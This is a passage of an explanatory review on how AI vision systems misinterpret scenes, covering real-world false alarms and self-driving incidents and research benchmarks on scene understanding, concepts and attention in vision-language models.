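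ZeroEyes employees review alerts before sending them, and they approved this one. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send the police than not to. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a reviewer who knows that the software has flagged a gun, and that seconds may matter, will tend to agree with it. If he is right, human review removes fewer false alarms than it seems to. Two independent checks that each pass 1% of harmless images would together pass only 0.01%, but the reviewer's check is not independent, because the reviewer sees the same misleading image and knows the software has flagged it.

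Police took no further action. The principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, though the student told police he hadn't been aware of how he was holding the clarinet. Her letter didn't mention his costume, and one parent complained that the omission made the system's mistake look more foolish than it was. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that figure is hard to evaluate without the number of false alarms over the same period.

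### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021, a nurse asked a San Francisco couple for photographs of their toddler's genital infection so that a doctor could review them before a video appointment. The father, Mark, took the pictures on his phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers. The doctor diagnosed the problem and prescribed antibiotics. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account for "harmful content", according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022).

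This is the clearest case involving a deep network. A tool Google had developed to find abuse images that were not already in a database flagged Mark's photographs, and those of a father in Houston in almost the same situation. Google says in *Using AI to help organizations detect and report child sexual abuse material* that the tool uses deep neural networks.

The reporter, who saw Mark's pictures, thought it was understandable that they had been flagged, given what they showed. The mistake was about why he had taken them. The photographs did not show that a nurse had asked for them, so even a system that interpreted the images perfectly might have made the same mistake. The police had information from outside the photographs. A detective in Houston quickly cleared the other father after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, and the San Francisco police, who had obtained the contents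 of Mark's account, concluded that no crime had occurred.

Google's employees did not correct the error. The company said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had also found a family video in the account problematic. It refused to restore the account even after Mark sent the police report. He lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs. The EFF, a digital rights group, concluded that both the software and the employees had failed.

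Two months after the story appeared, Jasper (2022) described Google's procedures in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. About 90% of the images the company reports match known abuse material. Its AI flags new images, and specialists check each one before Google reports it. Jasper promised that users would be able to submit more context with an appeal, including documents from independent professionals, the kind of evidence that had cleared the two fathers.

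Even a low error rate would affect many people at this scale. Google suspended about 270,000 accounts in the first half of 2022. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand, 270 people would have wrongly lost their accounts in those six months. The tool can also lead investigators to previously unidentified victims of child abuse. In 2021, the US clearing house for such reports alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims, but that count included the sons of the two fathers.

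### Driverless taxis, police and school buses

Drivers have to work out which rules apply at any moment. They don't need to respond to a police car parked outside a café, but the same car parked across a road may mean that nobody should pass. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had several incidents in situations like this.

At about 3:40 one morning in late November 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through a Los Angeles intersection where police were making a high-risk arrest after pursuing a stolen vehicle. Waymo said that the car had come to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an area that was still open and that other vehicles were also using (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025, *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*). The company said that the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. Police said that the car had not affected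 their tactics, and they closed the area to traffic afterwards.

A cautious driver might have inferred from the blocked street that something dangerous was happening nearby. The car seems to have treated the police vehicles as an obstacle to drive around, which would be a failure to grasp what the scene meant, but Waymo has not said what its software detected. Other traffic was also present, which suggests that some human drivers made the same choice.

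The mistake in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 was easier to trace. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

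The car responded correctly at first, and then the human who was supposed to prevent errors introduced one. Software seems to have been at fault in other cases. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus. That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, and said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding. An earlier update had not solved the problem. The Austin school district counted five more incidents after it, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

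On 5 November 2026, three self-driving Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 in California that was closed for construction, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers conducting a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow down to hold back traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California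 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Officials have not said whether the cars failed to detect the cones and signs, or detected them and still treated the road as open. The repair depends on which happened. A car that misses cones needs better detection, but a car that detects a patrol car and tries to overtake it needs to take into account why the patrol car is moving slowly.

### Descriptions that a user cannot check

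At Kenwood, the school's safety officials could look at the image and see that the alert was wrong. A blind person who uses software to describe a photograph often cannot check the description this way. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) describes interviews with and observations of six blind or visually impaired people, who placed a lot of trust in automatic captions. When a caption did not fit the text of a post, they tended to imagine details that would reconcile the two instead of suspecting the caption.

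The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people to test different wordings. Captions that emphasised the chance of being wrong, rather than the chance of being right, made participants more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption.

Those captions came from systems of the 2010s. Vision-language models now describe pictures far more accurately, but a user who hears many good descriptions has less reason to doubt a bad one. Fluent detail can also make an error harder to notice, because it leaves fewer gaps and contradictions. Asking follow-up questions helps only if the user knows what to ask, and models can omit hazards nobody asked about.

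## Do networks have the concepts that a scene's meaning depends on?

A photograph might show a woman handing a book to her neighbour over a garden fence. She could be giving it, lending it or returning it, and the picture might look the same in each case. To call it a loan, a viewer has to assume that the first woman owns the book and that both women expect her to get it back. A hug on a railway platform could also be a greeting or a farewell, depending on who is about to board the train.

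Examples like these suggest an argument that networks miss the meaning of scenes because they lack the necessary concepts. It has three premises:

1. The meaning of a scene often depends on concepts such as goal, cause, loan or farewell, which have no characteristic look.
2. Such concepts are parts of a model of the world, meaning connected knowledge of what things do, what causes what and what people want.
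3. Training on labels or captions gives a network associations between visual patterns and words instead of such a model.

There is good evidence that people use more than objects and visual features to interpret scenes. It is harder to test whether concepts must belong to a model of the world, because researchers disagree about what having such a model involves. The claim about training fits the networks of the 2010s well, but newer models have passed several tests that it suggests they should fail.

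### What people can do in a place

In *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of describing places: the objects in them, the activities that people said they could do there, and the activations of a late layer of AlexNet, an early object classifier. The researchers chose 30 kinds of place for which the three descriptions overlapped as little as possible. Twenty people then arranged photographs of these places on a screen, putting similar ones close together.

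To find out what each description contributed, the researchers predicted the distances between photographs from all three descriptions, then left one out and measured how much worse the prediction became:

unique contribution = variation explained by all three − variation explained by the other two

Together, the descriptions explained 50.3% of the variation in distances. The table divides up that explained portion and shows the same analysis for brain activity in the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes. The rows do not add up to 100% because the descriptions explained some of the same variation.

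| | Activities only | AlexNet only | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people sorted the photographs | 37.6% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| Activity in the place area | 0.3% | 71.1% | 5.3% |

Activities alone therefore explained about 19% (0.376 × 50.3%) of all the variation in how people sorted the photographs. An earlier study with 311 kinds of place also found that activities contributed the most and objects almost nothing.

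This supports the premise that people rely on more than objects and visual features, although knowing that people can swim somewhere is much simpler than recognising a loan. It is weaker evidence about what networks lack, because AlexNet had learned only to label objects, and a network trained on descriptions might represent activities much better. Even AlexNet's features on their own predicted the sorting almost as well as the activities did (average correlations of 0.26 and 0.29, not a statistically reliable difference).

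### What would count as having a concept?

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) argue that a word gives people access to a concept, which is connected to the rest of what they know. When someone says she had no knife and used her keys to open a parcel, listeners understand because they know what a knife is for and that a key can do some of what a knife does. If a woman says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and then explains that Fred is her dog, listeners understand without being told that dogs have to be fed and let out.

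It is difficult to turn this idea into a test. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reports on a workshop at which 30 researchers discussed whether machines could understand situations as people do. The "barrier of meaning" is a phrase of the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether artificial intelligence would ever get past it. The participants agreed with the intuition that the AI systems of 2018 had not. Instead of defining understanding, they listed things that tend to accompany it in people and other animals, including these:

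| Correlate of understanding | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Core knowledge | an early or innate grasp of objects, causes and other minds |
| Abstraction | applying what one has learned to very different situations, often by analogy |
| Active perception | looking for the information one needs |
| Causal models | knowing how things affect one another, and using this to predict and act |
| Metacognition | knowing about one's own thinking, including what one doesn't know |
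| Embodiment | having a body that interacts with the world, though researchers dispute whether this is necessary |

One participant suggested a test for the concept of jumping. A machine that had the concept would jump when told to, point out someone else who was jumping, and act out a jump with two fingers. It would also avoid hitting the ceiling and jump gently near people. A single association between the word and a picture could not produce all of these behaviors.

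Mitchell acknowledges that "understanding" and "meaning" are ill-defined. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called such terms "suitcase words" because people pack so many meanings into them. Another participant argued that anyone who thinks understanding is a single general process should first show that it is one in humans. If it is a collection of abilities, a network could have some of them and lack others. For instance, it might recognise that a photograph shows someone lending a book, but fail to predict that the owner will be annoyed if the book comes back wet. There would then be no yes-or-no answer to whether the network has the concept of a loan.

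Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, tried to test for causal models directly. They asked eight vision-language models questions about COCO photographs, such as what would happen to some beach umbrellas if a strong wind began to blow. The models first answered in ordinary sentences. In a second test, they had to write a causal chain before the answer, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Two language models scored the answers and chains from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated:

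abstraction gap = (score for text − score for chains) / score for text

On questions about how a scene would differ if something else had been true, the model CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for text and 1.37 for chains, a gap of (8.11 − 1.37) / 8.11, or 0.83. LLaVA-NeXT scored 7.94 and 7.61, a gap of 0.04. The other seven models had average gaps of at least 0.5. The researchers interpret these gaps as a sign that the models write fluently without grasping causes.

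Much of the gap may instead come from difficulty with an unusual format. CogVLM2 wrote an answer but no chain in 81% of cases, and another model left 76% of its responses blank. When the researchers asked for the text first and the chain second, one model's gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14. They argue that format isn't the main problem because models that struggled with arrows also struggled with comma-separated lists, but a comma-separated list of causes is also an unusual format.

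The gap has also disappeared in at least one newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 8.46 for chains and 8.60 for text. But the question already mentions the wind and the umbrellas, so anyone could write the chain without seeing the photograph. Gemini's score therefore doesn't prove that it has a causal model of the beach, and the test provides little evidence either way about whether concepts have to be parts of a model of the world.

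### Umbrellas made of leaves

The claim that training produces only associations is easier to test, because associations should fail in predictable ways. Lake and Murphy examined a captioning model trained on COCO images, including about 2,750 scenes with umbrellas and 1,600 with suitcases. It wrote good captions for new photographs of both, but it also described a car with its bonnet up as having a suitcase on top, and a dresser with open drawers as luggage. These objects look a little like open or stacked suitcases, but nobody could carry them as luggage.

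The researchers then used photographs of animals, such as frogs and an orangutan, sheltering from the rain under leaves or flowers. The model described one scene as a bird sitting on a car and another as a vase holding a flower, and only one caption mentioned an umbrella. The classifier ResNet-50 had recognised every ordinary umbrella in an earlier set of pictures, but for the animal photographs it ranked "umbrella" at a median of 181st out of 1,000 labels, and 42nd at best. Labels it ranked higher included "volcano" and "rotisserie".

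A person who understands what umbrellas are for can see that a leaf is serving as one. The classifier's low ranking of "umbrella" is not very surprising, because it was trained to name one main object. "Tree frog" is a better label than "umbrella" for a picture of a tree frog, and the network did choose it for one picture, but its choice of "volcano" is harder to excuse. The captioning model failed to recognise some of the animals, so its captions don't show whether it could have interpreted the leaf as an umbrella if it had recognised the orangutan.

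Lake and Murphy thought training on video or three-dimensional simulations might help, but they expected explaining how people describe scenes to require models with more explicit structure. Later vision-language models did much better on related tests without the kind of built-in structure Lake and Murphy had in mind.

### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can use the relations between things as well as the things themselves. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions made of the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption describes a tree inside a shopping cart and the second describes a cart up in a tree. A model that only associates pictures with individual words cannot tell which caption belongs to which photograph.

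The model scores how well each caption fits each photograph. Suppose that one photograph shows a nurse pushing a patient in a wheelchair and the other shows the patient pushing the nurse:

| | Photograph of nurse pushing | Photograph of patient pushing |
|---|---|---|
| "the nurse pushes the patient" | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "the patient pushes the nurse" | 0.75 | 0.72 |

For each photograph, the correct caption scores higher than the wrong one. But for the second caption, the wrong photograph scores higher than the correct one (0.75 against 0.72). The model therefore fails the group score, the strictest measure, which requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. Four random scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and the two correct pairings rank highest in four of them, so a model that guessed would pass 16.7% of the time.

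In 2022, every model that Thrush and colleagues tested scored below that level, while people scored 85.5%. Many models scored zero when both photographs came from the same series, showing the same people and background.

| | Group score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% |
| Best model in 2022 (VinVL) | 14.5% |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% |
| People | 85.5% |

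The figure for SigLIP 2-Giant comes from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). SigLIP models learn to match each picture with its own caption rather than with the captions of other pictures. The other captions nearly always contain different words, so a model can succeed without using word order, much as it can identify an elephant by its skin. A smaller SigLIP model, of the same type and size as the one that did well on the visual anagrams, scored only 10.3% on Winoground. Evidently, a network can combine the parts of an elephant correctly and still be poor at matching sentences to who is doing what in a picture.

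The two higher scores come from models that generate text. In *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, Bhattacharya (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, whose weights are public, and it scored 62.8%. Bhattacharya then extracted relations such as "dog, chases, cat" from each caption and had the model select the relevant ones before answering. This raised the score to 66.0%, or about 13 more examples out of 400. Most of the improvement since 2022 therefore came without these extracted relations.

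Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report that GPT-4.1 surpasses people, with 91.4%. They use a more lenient measure, which a model passes if its scores for the two correct pairings add up to more than its scores for the two wrong ones. In the wheelchair example, the correct pairings total 0.80 + 0.72 = 1.52 and the wrong ones 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45, so the model now passes. Guessing succeeds half the time. The comparison with people is unfair because the human raters saw one photograph and one caption at a time and didn't know that the examples came in matched sets. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw all four items together.

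GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was still about 16 points behind people on the strict measure, though newer models may have closed some of that gap. Some of the remaining errors don't concern relations. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of Winoground's examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual wording. Winoground is also a limited test of concepts such as loan or farewell, since many of its examples depend on visible positions. But the results do show that training on pictures and text can produce more than associations with individual words.

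### Einstein with a smartphone

Many pictures look odd only to someone who knows how the world works. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) describes a test called WHOOPS!, for which 30 designers made 500 such pictures with image generators. The designers started with two things that normally go together, such as Albert Einstein and a notebook, and replaced one of them. One picture shows Einstein holding a smartphone, and another shows a candle burning inside a sealed bottle.

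The researchers asked models to tell odd pictures from similar ordinary ones, where guessing would be right half the time, and to explain what was odd. Human judges decided whether the explanations were acceptable.

| | Odd or ordinary? | Acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, with extra training on the task | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-3, given a machine-written caption | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-3, given a caption written by a person | 74% | 68% |
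| People | 92% | 95% |

GPT-3 could not process pictures, so it relied entirely on captions. With machine-written captions, it was 62 percentage points behind people at explaining the pictures. Human-written captions reduced the gap by 35 points. More than half of the gap therefore came from the descriptions of the pictures rather than from a lack of knowledge about Einstein or candles. The result with human captions probably overstates what GPT-3 could do by itself, because the people who wrote them had already picked out the two things that did not belong together.

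Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) report in *Through the Looking Glass* that GPT-4o distinguished odd pictures from ordinary ones 79.9% of the time. On their own larger collection of 824 pictures, GPT-4o scored 81.6% and people scored 82.2%. A much simpler method beat both, scoring 87.6%. The researchers had a small vision-language model write several short statements about each picture, then trained a classifier to tell from the statements whether the picture was odd or ordinary. This worked partly because the small model tends to make contradictory statements about strange pictures.

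The classifier doesn't explain what is wrong with a picture, so a high score on this task doesn't show that a system knows why Einstein could not have owned a smartphone. Explanations are better evidence of that. Some models have continued to get even simple questions about unusual pictures wrong. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models answered only about 30% of questions about objects' colours correctly, and accuracy fell when a picture contradicted common sense. However, the models tested include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

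### Descriptions and the brain

Brain research gives a different reason to think that networks could make progress by learning from captions. In *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig and colleagues (2022) converted descriptions of scenes into language-model embeddings and found that these matched well with the brain activity of people looking at the scenes. Scenes with similar descriptions tended to produce similar activity.

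Doerig and colleagues also trained networks to predict the embedding of a picture's description from the picture. These networks modelled brain activity better than networks of the same design trained on category labels for the same pictures. The researchers suggest that the goal of the human visual system may be to produce something like a description of a scene's meaning. If so, training on captions could bring a network's computations closer to the brain's. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) adds that people's judgements of the similarity between scenes converge with their judgements of the similarity between the scenes' descriptions.

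A good match with the brain doesn't require a model of the world, though. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that in brain areas that respond to places, bodies and faces, caption embeddings predicted activity almost as well as features computed from the pictures. It also cites evidence that the match depends mainly on the meanings of the individual words in a caption. The captions "a nurse pushing a patient" and "a patient pushing a nurse" contain the same words, so an embedding could match the brain well while containing little information about who is pushing whom.

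Groen and colleagues found that people relied heavily on what they could do in a place when they sorted places, but responses in the brain's place area hardly reflected this. Features from AlexNet, a network trained on object labels, predicted those responses best. A network could therefore match this part of the brain closely and still lack some of the knowledge that people use to interpret scenes. The brain studies show that networks trained on descriptions capture more of a scene's content than networks trained on labels, but they don't establish whether such training also teaches a network about causes and goals.

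### Why did the runner stop?

The most demanding recent test covers things that a picture or video implies but does not show. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 522 tasks, such as working out why someone in a video stops running after a bus, or whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answered in their own words, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion the question's writer had set.

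| What the question is about | People | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future events, and their causes | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Space and physical possibilities | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Intentions, beliefs and social roles | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and unseen consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| All tasks | 93.1% | 53.6% |

GPT-6-astra scored highest of the 25 models, at 53.6%. It scored only 6.6% without the pictures and videos, so it could not have reached its full score by guessing from the questions. Scores have also been rising quickly. GPT-6-sol, from the same company, scored 31.2%, and the later GPT-6.1-sol scored 46.6%. But 21 of the 25 models did worst on questions about people's minds and social roles, which depend most on concepts such as goal and farewell.

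The selection of questions favors people. Reviewers kept only 15% of the 3,466 tasks that writers produced, and they rejected any whose answer they did not all agree on. This removed questions that people find ambiguous, but it can't explain why the best model fails almost half of the remaining questions.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to mistakes of perception, such as misjudging a size or which way someone is facing, 41% to mistakes about things the picture only implies, and only 5% to faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right. Google similarly attributed most errors on its exam to visual perception. On questions about what someone intends or believes, the most common causes of error were a missed visual cue (39%), a misjudged intention (23%) and a misidentified object or role (22%).

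When the researchers let models use software tools to inspect the pictures and videos again, errors from missed cues fell from 154 to 110 across four combinations of model and software. A model that answers correctly after a closer look probably already had the concept that the question required. But concepts also tell people where to look, so some missed cues may result from failing to apply a concept at the right moment. Someone who realises that the runner wants to catch the bus will check whether it is pulling away, while a model that doesn't take the runner's goal into account has no particular reason to.

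The tools did not close the gap, as GPT-6-astra reached 59.3% with them on 388 tasks. Even so, a system that had learned only which words go with which visual patterns would be unlikely to answer more than half of these questions, since the answers are not visible and the wording of the questions provides few clues. The premise that training produces only associations is therefore too strong for the best current models. Their results are more consistent with having concepts that they can apply in some scenes but not in others, including many that almost any adult would understand.

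## Do networks attend to the parts of a scene that matter?

A viewer who wants to know why the runner stopped chasing the bus has to check the bus and can ignore most of the street. People constantly choose where to look because their eyes resolve fine detail only in a small central part of the visual field. A network has no such limit, but some parts of the picture still affect its answer more than others. In most everyday scenes, vision-language models depend on the same key object as people, though they give large and central objects too much weight. They can also fail to mention a danger because the user asked about something else.

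### Selective attention, saliency and self-attention

In psychology, selective attention means prioritizing some parts of a scene over others because of a goal or because of what those parts mean. People do much of this by moving their eyes, so the parts they don't look at stay blurred.

Saliency is how strongly a region stands out. Low-level saliency depends on contrast, colour and edges, and a program can calculate it without recognising anything. Semantic saliency depends on what a region contributes to the meaning of the scene. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2025) illustrates the difference with a photograph of someone changing the batteries in a television remote control. A sheet of blue paper has the strongest contrast, but removing it would not change the scene's meaning, whereas removing the remote control would. The term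 "saliency map" can mean a prediction of where people will look or a heat map of where they did look, according to the review *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization*.

Self-attention is a calculation inside a transformer. For every square of the picture, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one square, it multiplies that square's query by each square's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each square. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The updated square's new numbers are the weighted average of all the squares' values.

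Suppose that the network is updating the square that shows the spectacles in the hospital photograph. To keep the sum short, suppose also that it draws on only three squares and that each value is a single number:

| Square | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man's hands | 2 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| The bed | 1 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.98 |
| The wall | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.00 |
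| Sum | | 1.000 | | 7.63 |

The new number for the spectacles is 7.63. Even the wall gets a weight of 9%, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. The network updates all the other squares at the same time. With 1,024 squares, that takes about a million weights (1,024 × 1,024), and a transformer computes many such sets in each layer.

A person who looks at one part of a scene sees the rest in less detail, but self-attention excludes nothing. A large weight means only that one square of the picture passes a large share of its value to another at one point in the calculation, and if the value is small, the effect is small too. *What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See* gives an example in which one set of weights linked every object in a scene to a motorcycle. This pattern is hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that the motorcycle mattered most to the model's answer.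 Finding out which parts of a picture affect a network's answer therefore requires changing the picture and measuring how the answer changes.

### Maps of meaning

Researchers can track people's eye movements to study what draws their gaze. Early computer models predicted gaze from low-level saliency. John Henderson and Taylor Hayes thought meaning was a better guide, and in 2017 they introduced the meaning map, which measures meaning across a whole picture. To make one, they cut a photograph into several hundred overlapping circles and show each circle on its own to people, who rate how informative or recognisable it is from 1 to 6. They then average the ratings where circles overlap to get a value for every point in the picture.

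Meaning and low-level saliency often coincide, since photographers tend to make important things stand out. The review *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* reports that both predicted where people looked, but only meaning still did so after researchers controlled for the overlap. Meaning was also the better predictor when people were describing scenes or their functions, according to *Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description*.

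In *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks*, Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021) compared meaning maps with a stronger alternative, DeepGaze II, a network trained on records of human gaze. It starts from the features of VGG-19, the object classifier that could not recognise glass figurines. Twenty students looked freely at photographs of indoor scenes, and the researchers correlated each kind of map with where the students looked in 36 ordinary ones.

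| Map | What it uses | Median correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze II | features for recognising objects, and training on gaze | 0.83 |
| Meaning map | people's ratings of isolated circles | 0.77 |
| GBVS | low-level contrast | 0.62 |

The students also saw a second version of each scene with one object out of place, such as a shoe instead of a hairbrush on a bathroom sink. They looked at the sink more when it held the shoe. Neither the meaning maps nor DeepGaze II gave that spot a higher value. Pedziwiatr and colleagues concluded that people respond to meaning, but that meaning maps measure visual features that usually accompany it.

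Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021) replied in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes* that they had deliberately left context out of the original maps, and that a shoe by itself is no more informative than a hairbrush. They also argued that raters follow their instructions. When asked whether a circle showed something a person could grasp, raters gave the same circles different ratings, which they would not have done if they had been judging visual features. In *There is no evidence that meaning maps capture semantic information*, Pedziwiatr and colleagues maintained that nobody had yet shown the maps to predict gaze better than high-level visual features do.

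A newer kind of meaning map lets raters see the whole scene beside each circle, but this didn't solve the problem of the shoe. *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2022) found that these maps gave out-of-place objects no more meaning than ordinary ones. In a larger follow-up, raters found out-of-place objects slightly less meaningful. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because raters judge how "informative or recognizable" a circle is, and out-of-place objects are harder to recognise.

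Henderson and colleagues' evidence about instructions is good reason to think the ratings reflect some kind of meaning. But the meaning of a scene depends on how the things in it relate to one another, and ratings of isolated circular patches cannot capture that.

*Transformers bridge vision and language to estimate and understand scene meaning* (Hayes and Henderson, 2023) presents DeepMeaning, a network that predicts how meaningful people would rate each small patch of a photograph. It uses an image encoder trained on more than two billion pictures paired with text. For indoor scenes, its maps correlated with human meaning maps at 0.86, almost as well as the maps of two groups of raters correlated with each other (0.87). For outdoor scenes, the correlation was 0.76. DeepMeaning's maps predicted gaze about as well as the human maps did.

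Hayes and Henderson then warped one region in each of 40 photographs, preserving its basic visual properties but making its contents unrecognisable. DeepMeaning's ratings for those regions fell sharply, whereas three deep saliency models had failed this test in earlier work. Captions generated from the encoder's features correctly named 82 objects in the original regions and five in the warped ones. Saliency models can fail this test and still learn something related to meaning. *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* found that what three such models learn is mainly associated with high-level meaning and low-level saliency.

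DeepMeaning has the same weakness as a BagNet, because it rates each patch separately. It would give the spectacles the same rating whether or not a woman was standing in the doorway.

### What people look at without a task

Murlidaran and Eckstein measured semantic saliency in a way that accounts for the whole scene. They photographed 18 minimal pairs, each showing nearly the same objects in nearly the same places. In one pair, a projector is essential to what is happening in one picture and irrelevant in the other, while the reverse is true of some clothes. To find out which objects mattered, they erased one object at a time, asked people to describe the altered picture, and had others rate how much the description differed from descriptions of the original.

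Two hundred students took part in the main experiment, 50 in each of four groups. They saw one picture from each pair for two seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. One group had no task. The others had to describe the scene, count objects or search for a particular object. Leaving out glances at people in the pictures, the gaze of those without a task most resembled the gaze of those who had to describe the scene:

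| Task compared with free viewing | Correlation between gaze patterns |
|---|---|
| Describing the scene | 0.54 |
| Counting objects | 0.42 |
| Searching for an object | 0.32 |

People given no task looked more often at the object whose removal changed the description most than at irrelevant objects, the most salient object, or the object with the highest value on a meaning map. The objects' appearance cannot explain this, since the same object was essential in one picture of a pair and irrelevant in the other.

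Viewers looked at the people in the photographs even more often than at any object, starting with their first eye movement. This also fits the idea that viewers are trying to understand the scene, because erasing people or their hands changed the description most in 28 of the 36 pictures.

Looking at the right object helps people to understand a scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein tested this because viewers might instead work out what is happening before they look at the objects involved. They had two further groups of 15 keep their eyes on either the essential object or an irrelevant one for half a second. Those looking at the essential object wrote better descriptions, measured by similarity to descriptions from people who had unlimited time.

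The method is much better at identifying the object people look at most than at predicting everywhere they look. DeepGaze and meaning maps predicted the overall pattern of gaze about as well as it did. All the pictures also showed a person, or at least a hand, doing something, whereas a photograph of a forest may have no single object on which its meaning depends.

### Removing one object at a time

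*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* applies the same idea to vision-language models. In the ten-year comparison of models, researchers had covered a third of each picture with a black patch. Here they erased single objects and left a natural-looking scene. The procedure has five steps:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in a photograph, and another program outlines them.
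2. An image generator erases one object and fills in the gap. It repeats this with the original photograph for each of the other objects.
3. People and models write one sentence about what might be happening in each version, leaving out objects that don't help to explain the scene.
4. A language model converts every sentence into an embedding, and the researchers calculate the cosine similarity between each description of the original and each description of the altered version.
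5. The score of the erased object is one minus the mean of these similarities.

Suppose that the researchers erase the woman's spectacles from the man's hands in the hospital photograph, and that they have two descriptions of each version. If the four similarities are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is:

1 − (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

If erasing the pillow gives a mean similarity of 0.9, the pillow scores 0.1, so the spectacles matter more. Two descriptions of the same picture are rarely identical, so even an irrelevant object usually scores a little above zero. The scores are therefore useful for comparing the objects in a scene with one another.

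The experiment used 307 everyday photographs and 1,306 altered versions. The 227 participants wrote 16,603 usable descriptions, about ten for each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. Each of the 19 models described every picture five times. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as much smaller ones.

The vision-language models agreed with people on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes. This is much closer to the 73% agreement between two groups of people than to the roughly 25% expected from choosing at random among each scene's three to six candidates. The models also did better than two networks trained to outline whatever people find most eye-catching, which matched people in 35% to 48% of scenes, depending on how the researchers scored them. The gap between people and the vision-language models remained when the researchers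 used a different program to erase the objects or different embeddings.

People did not always agree with one another, so the researchers divided the scenes into four equal groups by how firmly they agreed on the key object:

| Agreement among people | Average model matched people | One group of people matched another |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of scenes | 34% | 29% |
| Second-lowest | 51% | 65% |
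| Second-highest | 74% | 99% |
| Highest | 92% | 100% |

The human figures in the last two rows are high partly because the researchers used the same descriptions to sort the scenes. The model figures are more informative. When a scene clearly depends on one object, the average model nearly always relies on it too. Most disagreement is over scenes where the key object is less obvious.

### What models give too much weight

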